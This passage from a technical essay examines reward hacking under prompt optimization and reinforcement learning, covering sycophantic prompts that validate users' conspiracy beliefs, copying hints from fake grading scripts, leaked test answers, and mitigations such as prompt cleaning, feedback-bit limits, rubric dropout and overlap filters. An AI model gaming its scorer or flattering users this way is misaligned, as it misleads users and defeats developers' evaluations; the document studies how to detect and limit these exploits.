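Among prompts that led to frequent exploitation, "a significant majority" described the exploitation. Models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in all three tasks. In Targeted Sycophancy, their reasoning only sometimes showed that they didn't believe what they were telling the user. It very rarely mentioned that the answer depended on how trusting the user was, and was much less clear about this than the prompt above.

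The choice of tasks favors prompts in this comparison. Biddulph and Carroll deliberately picked exploits that a model can carry out without reasoning about them in writing, such as agreeing with someone, which takes no planning. Cheating on a coding test usually takes planning, so it tends to show up in the model's reasoning. Prompts would probably have a smaller advantage on such tasks.

The two rates also measure different things, because a prompt applies to every response, while a chain of thought covers only one. If 5% of a trained model's responses mention its exploit, and the mentions are independent, someone who reads 100 responses has a 99% chance of seeing at least one mention. Occasional mentions may therefore be enough to discover an exploit, though not to catch each use of it. The prompt's practical advantage is that a person can read it before the model answers anyone.

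### Removing the exploit

Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete the parts of the optimized prompts that described exploitation. The model given the edited prompts generally exploited the scorer less often. Its reward from the flawed scorer fell, and its true reward, the researchers' measure of the intended task, generally rose.

In the MMLU calculation above, cleaning the prompt so that the model stopped following hints would raise accuracy from 40% to 80% but lower the reward from 0.9 to 0.4, so GEPA would reject the edit. The cleaning therefore has to happen after the optimization, or later rounds could put the exploit back. Cleaning in every round could also favor exploits worded so that the cleaning model misses them.

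The rise in true reward is relative to the exploiting prompt. If the cleaned prompt only returned the model to its original behavior, the company could have kept the starting prompt and skipped the optimization. Biddulph and Carroll report that cleaning preserved legitimate performance gains, so the optimized prompts must also have included useful advice. Their examples are advice on finding the best answer and on structuring a response.

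They also illustrate the procedure by cleaning the shortened Targeted Sycophancy prompt, although their experiments didn't combine the two steps. Cleaning removes the sorting of users and everything written for believers. The remaining instruction is to reply that there is no scientific evidence, cite psychology, neuroscience, stress or fatigue, and make professional-sounding recommendations such as therapy.

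This is a clear improvement for users whose ideas are mistaken or speculative, and the task includes only such users. But a person whose former partner really had hidden a tracker in their car could get the same reply. Cleaning the prompt leaves this instruction in place because it isn't part of the exploit, even though it is suited to the mix of cases in the training data. The ban on answering "unknown" in Melcer and colleagues' logic puzzles had the same weakness. A cleaned prompt still needs testing on cases that the training data left out.

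### Instructions that look harmless

In a few cases, the cleaning model removed the main description of an exploit but left wording that still encouraged it. Exploitation was lower than with the original prompt, but it didn't stop. Biddulph and Carroll give three examples:

- A prompt can contain sample responses that demonstrate the exploit without explaining it.
- In the multiple-choice task, some hints take the form of a fake Python script that appears to grade the model against a particular answer. When the prompt described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script," the model copied the script's answer more often.
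- In Targeted Sycophancy, an instruction to use jargon such as "Neurological," "Quantum," "Surveillance" and "RFID" (radio tags) tended to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience.

Three of the four jargon words come from the explanations meant for believers, so the jargon is not only a matter of style. It is hard to write a skeptical reply about someone's suspicions when the model has to include "quantum" and "surveillance".

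Biddulph and Carroll think a person could probably handle this by looking for odd passages that might be exploits. That seems reasonable for the line about the grading script, which has no obvious place in a prompt for exam questions. It would be harder in a long prompt where most instructions are somewhat odd. A more reliable check is to remove each passage in turn and measure how the model's behavior changes. The researchers could do this because they knew what the exploit was and how to count it. A company that doesn't know its scorer's weaknesses would need an independent evaluation of the task.

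### What a readable prompt makes possible

The argument for readability is that reinforcement learning stores what it learns in the model's weights, while a prompt optimizer stores it in text. Nobody can simply read or delete a strategy stored in weights. The model's reasoning may reveal it, but some models answer without written reasoning, and a strategy for rare inputs may not appear until one of them comes up. A prompt optimizer doesn't change the weights, so if a critique reveals the scorer's criteria, they can affect later answers only through prompt text that a person can inspect and edit.

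The optimized prompt can also help people fix the scorer. If it includes an instruction to follow hints, developers can remove accidental hints from the training questions. If it includes an instruction to praise every link in a word chain, they can strip out the model's commentary before the judge sees the chain. Any model trained on the corrected task would benefit, including one trained with reinforcement learning. Biddulph and Carroll suggest running a prompt optimizer partly to find out what a reward encourages.

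This is a good argument for optimizing prompts instead of weights, but it doesn't favor critiques over scores. The rewriter apparently had no critiques, and its prompts were still mostly readable. Critiques might make an exploit more explicit, because a rewriter that is given the scorer's criteria can write them into the prompt. A search that relies on scores may keep a phrase that works for reasons nobody understands, as OPRO did with some of its math instructions. But critiques might also make exploits more common. Running the same three tasks with and without the scorer's explanations would test both possibilities.

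Readability helps only if the reader recognizes the problem. An instruction to validate conspiracy theories for trusting users would alarm almost anyone. The contract-review preamble that Wahi described was just as readable, but legal terms look appropriate in a contract review. A cleaning model would probably also keep the support prompt's instruction to cite a policy number. The three tasks show that people can find blatant exploits in a prompt, but they provide less evidence about exploits that resemble sensible advice.

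### When the prompt doesn't reveal the exploit

A prompt may contain no trace of an exploit that the model already uses. In an early version of Word Chain, the instructions asked the model to assess each phrase "with a ruthlessly critical eye," but even before optimization the model often wrote no self-critique. It was already avoiding admissions that would have lowered its score, so the optimizer didn't need to add anything to the prompt to encourage this. Biddulph and Carroll instead asked the model to list as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid, which made it more candid at the start of optimization.

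A prompt that shows no sign of an exploit is weak evidence that the scorer is sound. Language models often flatter users without being told to, so optimizing for a scorer that rewards flattery might not add any instruction to flatter. Measuring the exploited behavior before optimization would help, but only if someone knows what to look for.

Prompts also don't capture everything that reinforcement learning finds. In two of the three tasks, no optimized prompt earned as much reward as the trained models, and the teacher's responses closed only part of the gap. Some strategies may be hard to put into words, and GEPA makes a few large edits while reinforcement learning makes many small adjustments. With a flawed reward, a lower score isn't necessarily worse, since the missing points could come from exploitation. But a model trained on the same reward may have learned exploits that the optimized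 prompt doesn't describe.

Some prompts work but aren't readable. Some optimizers, such as GCG, use numerical gradients to search for strings of tokens that change a model's behavior, and the results can look random. Biddulph and Carroll never saw a completely uninterpretable prompt from GEPA, and don't expect any unless someone trains the rewriter to produce them. But they also suggest training the rewriter with reinforcement learning, as one way to close the gap between prompt optimization and reinforcement learning. If that training rewarded only the prompts' scores, it would do nothing to keep the prompts readable.

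## Feedback that stops short of a full critique

The rewriter in Biddulph and Carroll's experiment apparently never saw a critique, yet one reward per response was enough for it to learn which users to flatter. Developers can choose among many levels of feedback between a full critique and a single number per prompt. Withholding feedback may keep an optimizer from tailoring a prompt to particular test cases and may make a flawed scorer harder to exploit. The first benefit has a mathematical guarantee, but the second has only some experimental support, mostly from experiments that trained model weights.

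### What each setting hides

| Feedback | What it hides from the rewriter | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution traces and a score, without the judge's reasons | Why the scorer gave or withheld points | The rewriter has to guess which faults mattered | Large gains over scores alone when optimizing harnesses |
| Sub-scores without prose | How an output failed each criterion | Vaguer edits | Far fewer rollouts needed than with a total score |
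| Rounded scores | Small differences between prompts | Real but small improvements go unnoticed | Mostly theoretical |
| Accept or reject | The size of every difference | No sign of how close an edit came | Prevents decline but adds little improvement |
| A random subset of criteria each round | Some of the criteria, some of the time | Noisier comparisons | Tested on model weights |
| Critiques from one judge, selection by another | The selecting judge's reasons | A second judge, and more rejected edits | Indirect, from the law exam prompts |

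Developers who worry about criteria leakage should give up the sub-scores before the traces, since most of what a trace shows would still be useful under a different scorer. But a rewriter can still infer some criteria by comparing high-scoring and low-scoring traces.

Prompt optimizers often combine critiques of training examples with an accept-or-reject check on a validation set. *When Gradients Collide* tested this combination when optimizing prompts for judges of news summaries. The check rejected any new prompt that increased the judge's average error. In one setting without it, the correlation between the judge's scores and experts' ratings fell from 0.283 to 0.184 within seven rounds. Correlations mostly stayed flat with the check, but only two of the five settings that used it ever improved on the starting prompt, and only slightly, which suggests that rejecting bad edits doesn't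 help the rewriter write better ones.

### A limit on fitting the held-out cases

Suppose the support company holds out n emails, and the optimizer receives information about them only through B bits of feedback, where each accept-or-reject decision is one bit. If the training emails and the optimizer's random choices are independent of the held-out emails, the final prompt can depend on the held-out emails only through that feedback. B bits can form at most 2^B different messages, so the optimizer can return at most 2^B different prompts.

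In principle, someone could list all of these prompts before drawing the held-out emails. For any one prompt on the list, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how far its held-out average is likely to be from its true average, meaning the average over all the emails the company might receive:

probability of a gap larger than ε ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

The optimizer might happen to return the prompt with the most misleading score, so the guarantee has to cover the whole list. Adding up the probabilities for all 2^B prompts gives

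probability that any prompt has a gap larger than ε ≤ 2^B × 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to d and solving for ε gives the limit. With probability at least 1 − d,

gap ≤ √((B ln 2 + ln(2/d)) / (2n))

The following figures are for 240 held-out emails and d = 0.05:

| Feedback about the held-out emails | Bits | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.09 |
| Ten accept-or-reject decisions | 10 | 0.15 |
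| Ten scores rounded to the nearest 10% | 35 | 0.24 |
| Ten scores rounded to the nearest 1% | 67 | 0.32 |
| Ten exact counts of emails passed | 79 | 0.35 |
| One critique of about 40 words | 2,000 | No guarantee |

For the critique, the formula gives a limit of 1.70, which is meaningless because two averages between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. The company would need about 31,000 held-out emails to lower the limit for that one critique to 0.15. Rounding scores to whole percentages is hardly better than giving exact counts, because the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible scores.

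The counting argument comes from research on data analysts who test a series of hypotheses on the same held-out data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) that if the earlier results fit into k bits, they can lead to at most 2^k different next analyses, so the chance of a misleading result grows by at most a factor of 2^k.

The limit holds only if the held-out emails are independent draws from the same source as future emails and every score lies between 0 and 1. B must also count everything the optimizer learns about the held-out emails, including error messages and any decision to stop early because of the results. If a near-copy of a held-out email is in the training set, critiques of that copy pass on information that B doesn't count.

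Repeated runs on the same held-out set also add to the total. If the company runs the optimizer three times with ten accept-or-reject decisions each and keeps the best result, the feedback totals 30 bits and the limit rises from 0.15 to 0.23. Machine learning competitions have the same problem when one participant opens several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, even with a leaderboard designed to resist overfitting.

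The formula describes the worst case, so a prompt can have a small gap even when the formula guarantees nothing. Most of the 2,000 bits in a critique may be general advice that applies as well to new emails. The formula is also of little use with small test sets. For the 24 validation tasks in Lumer and colleagues' research-agent experiment, the limit is 0.28 even for a prompt chosen with no feedback.

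### Reusable holdouts and the Ladder

When an optimizer's edits are rarely accepted, each check reveals less than one bit on average. Suppose the company allows 100 checks but stops the run after the third accepted edit. There are only 166,751 ways to place at most three acceptances among 100 checks, compared with 2^100 possible sequences of decisions without that cap. With 240 emails, the cap lowers the limit on the gap from 0.39 to 0.18.

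Dwork and colleagues built two methods on this principle. In SparseValidate, an analyst asks yes-or-no questions about the held-out data, and the record of the answers stays short as long as most answers are as expected. Thresholdout compares a result on the training data with the same result on the held-out data. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that. Otherwise, the analyst receives a figure with random noise added. The number of questions Thresholdout can answer safely grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided the analyst doesn't overfit too often.

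*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) adapted the idea to competition leaderboards. These are close to what a prompt optimizer needs because only the best entry so far matters. Its algorithm compares each new entry with the participant's previous best. If the new entry is better by at least a fixed step, the algorithm publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a step of 0.05, a score can improve only about 20 times, however many entries the participant submits.

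Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, relied on limiting how often people could submit and how precisely it reported scores. Blum and Hardt regard these limits as heuristics and show that the error under such a system can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. When they simulated a participant who deliberately exploited the leaderboard, Kaggle's scores quickly became unreliable, while the Ladder's had only a small bias. On submissions from a real Kaggle competition, however, the two leaderboards did not differ significantly, and there had been little overfitting. Ordinary participants apparently learned much less from the scores than the theory allows, and the same may be true of many prompt optimizers.

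The Ladder's general guarantee also needs large test sets. With 240 cases and ten checks, the error bound in Blum and Hardt's theorem is at least about 0.48, whatever the step. A team with a few hundred cases would do better to fix the number of checks in advance and use the simpler formula.

### A small gap with a bad prompt

All these guarantees compare a score on some cases with the same scorer's average on others, so the support prompt with its invented policy numbers would pass with a gap of zero. The bits formula limits how closely a prompt can fit the sample of emails, but not how well it can exploit a flawed criterion, because the flaw is the same in every sample.

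Withholding the criteria doesn't prevent this kind of exploitation. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the model received only one number per response during training, but it still learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. When a weak judge supplied the reward, performance on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain, while the training reward kept rising. The training used far more scored responses than a prompt optimizer would, and a search with ten scores could discover far less. But selection can still find a flaw through one lucky edit, as it did with Wahi's broken code-quality judge.

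Less detailed feedback can also leave the optimizer with nothing useful to learn. In the research-agent experiment, neither run with single-number feedback improved on new topics.

### Hiding some criteria each round

A scorer can disclose its criteria and still make them harder to exploit by changing which ones count. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tested this in reinforcement learning. At each training step, they removed a random share of the rubric's criteria from the reward, always keeping at least three. A trick that satisfies only one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is removed. All responses to a question were scored on the same remaining criteria, because otherwise one could beat the others just by being scored on easier criteria.

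They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the models on separate benchmarks with different rubrics. This is a fairly independent evaluation, since both the judge and the criteria were new. The table shows this stronger judge's average scores late in training, from step 400 to step 600, with no criteria dropped, about 30% dropped, and about 50% dropped:

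| Model size (billions of parameters) | Medical, none | Medical, 30% | Medical, 50% | Science, none | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout raised the late scores in 11 of 12 comparisons and left the other unchanged. Yang and colleagues recommend dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria. At 60%, the largest model scored 27.7 on medical questions, slightly worse than without dropout, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes an answer good.

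Dropout slowed the decline in quality but didn't stop it. On science questions, the largest model peaked at 67.5 without dropout and then fell 21.5 points, while with half the criteria dropped it peaked at 69.8 and fell 16.4 points. Stopping the run without dropout near its peak would have been better than continuing with dropout, but knowing when the peak has passed requires a stronger judge.

Yang and colleagues ran nearly every setting only once, so small gains may be due to chance. They ran 50% dropout twice for the 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions. One run scored 26.2, as in the table, but the other scored 23.1, no better than the 23.2 without dropout. The science gains at 8 billion parameters are much larger than the difference between those two runs and harder to attribute to chance.

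A variant called Block Dropout handles criteria that repeat each other. If three criteria all reward a policy reference and each has a separate 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear together only one time in eight, so a trick that satisfies them usually still raises the score. Block Dropout drops all three together half the time. It did better than ordinary dropout in all six reported comparisons, but the comparison for the 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions used the weaker of two ordinary dropout runs. The stronger run beat both Block Dropout runs.

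Yang and colleagues also tested the opposite approach, which gives more weight to criteria that some responses meet and others miss. It scored 27.0 on medical questions, below the 28.2 of ordinary training. They suggest it may concentrate training on the criteria the model is learning to exploit. A critique that lists only the failed criteria might affect a rewriter similarly, though the experiment didn't involve critiques.

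### What would have to hold for prompts

Yang and colleagues changed only model weights, and their method might not carry over to prompts. Training makes many small adjustments, so a model is slow to learn a trick that is rewarded only half the time, but a prompt rewriter can write a complete instruction for a criterion after reading about it once. If half the criteria are hidden in each of ten rounds, the chance that a particular criterion stays hidden throughout is about one in a thousand.

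The optimizer would also have to remove the instruction when its criterion is hidden. In the support example it wouldn't, because once the prompt requires a policy number, hiding that criterion removes the reward for the number but adds no penalty, so deleting the line wouldn't raise the score. Dropout would help only if the instruction lowered the score elsewhere, for instance by pushing replies over the word limit.

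A stricter rule could require every edit to raise the score under several non-overlapping subsets of the criteria. The policy-number instruction would fail because it helps with only one criterion. An instruction to stay under 120 words would also fail, even though the company wants it.

The optimizer would also need to compare the old and new prompts on the same subset. This needn't take much computation, because a judge can grade all the criteria in one call, as it did for Yang and colleagues, and the program can recalculate old scores from the stored results. The rubric would need to be long enough, too. Yang and colleagues' training rubrics averaged almost 30 criteria, but the support rubric has four, so keeping at least three would mean hiding at most one.

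Finally, the number of rounds matters. On average, dropout changes only the scale of the differences between responses. Its effect comes from the noise it adds, which is greatest when a response scores highest because of a single heavily weighted criterion. Over 600 training steps, the noise may average out in favor of broadly better responses. Over ten edits, it might make the optimizer keep the wrong prompts. Yang and colleagues treat the explanation as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

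### Several judges

Another way to avoid relying on one scorer is to use several judges. The result then depends on how the optimizer combines their scores. Suppose two judges give prompt A 0.9 and 0.3, and give prompt B 0.6 and 0.5:

| Prompt | Average | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

An optimizer that averages the scores keeps A, which may be exploiting the first judge. One that uses the lowest score or the product favors B. *When Gradients Collide* cites earlier work on optimizing prompts for several goals, in which multiplying the scores balanced the goals better than a more elaborate gradient-based method. But that work combined scores for different qualities of the output, rather than different judges' scores for the same quality.

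Taking the lowest score also lets the harshest judge decide most cases, even if that judge is wrong. Elganayni and colleagues' ensemble, which took the lowest score, did little to improve the law exam answers.

A second judge helps only where it doesn't share the first one's mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* classified 53,447 cases in which a training judge gave credit that three stronger judges unanimously refused. In 36.0% of them, the judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole. In 34.6%, it credited something the response never stated, and in 29.4% it accepted a related but different point. The weaker training judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. This suggests that a trick such as mentioning half of what a criterion requires could work on both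 judges, though it doesn't prove that they fail on the same responses.

Developers could also use one judge's critiques to write edits and another judge's scores to choose among them. The rewriter would never read the second judge's reasons, so it couldn't copy the phrases that judge rewards directly from them. Selection could still favor those phrases if they appeared by chance, and if both judges used the same rubric, any gap in it would remain. The law exam prompts transferred well between judges, which is encouraging, but Elganayni and colleagues didn't use separate judges for critiques and selection.

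Using the stronger judge for selection is also expensive. It is the natural choice because errors in selection determine which prompts survive. But selection usually requires many more judgments than commenting does, and the stronger judge in Yang and colleagues' experiment cost at least 20 times as much per token as the training judge. They note that random subsets of a rubric behave somewhat like a panel of scorers without extra judge calls.

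### Filters on the prompt text

Instead of restricting what the rewriter reads, developers can inspect what it writes. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* has the most detailed filter of this kind. Its system evolves guidelines for writing prompts, and a language model follows them while looking at the reference answer. To stop that model from copying the answer, the filter breaks the text into overlapping sequences of six characters and calculates

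overlap = answer sequences that appear in the prompt ÷ all answer sequences

Both counts leave out sequences already in the user's question. If the answer contains 200 new sequences and the prompt repeats 90 of them, the overlap is 0.45. The researchers set a maximum overlap between 0.25 and 0.45 for each task, low enough to catch copying but high enough to reject almost none of the benchmarks' own complete prompts. The model gets up to eight attempts to write an acceptable prompt. If they all fail, the system uses the user's original question.

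This measure can miss a short answer when the reference includes a long explanation, because a final "42" makes up very little of the text. The filter therefore also bans phrases such as "The final answer is." On medical questions, overlap alone rejected 6.7% of the prompts written before optimization, and adding the banned phrases raised this to 18.0%. On programming tasks, the figure was 3.1% with or without the banned phrases.

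The optimizer has no information about the filter, so it can't tailor guidelines to evade it, but it still sometimes favored guidelines that leaked answers by accident. Asking another model to reconstruct the answer from the prompt can detect some paraphrases that the filter misses, but the researchers considered this too resource-intensive to do for every prompt during optimization.

The paper also prints a prompt that GEPA produced without this filter for programming tasks with incomplete descriptions. The prompt contains both copied answers and guesses about the scorer. For a surface-area function, it gives the exact result that a test expects for an input of 5 (78.53750000000001) and a formula that is supposed to produce it, but the formula gives about 157. A program that searched the prompt for expected test results would find the copied number.

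Elsewhere, the prompt has the model "explicitly consider hidden-test conventions" and write a function that accepts either of two interpretations, so that typical tests pass. These instructions are about the scorer but contain no answer to search for. GPT-4.1-mini solved 34.1% of the tasks with GEPA's prompts, barely more than the 33.9% it solved with the original ones.

A filter could compare prompts with the rubric instead of with the answers, but overlap with a rubric is often desirable. In the support example, the filter would flag both the word limit and the policy number, and someone would still have to decide which the company really wants. An unwritten habit, such as the contract judge's preference for standard legal terms, has no rubric text to compare. The filter would need a list of those terms, so someone would already have to know about the habit.
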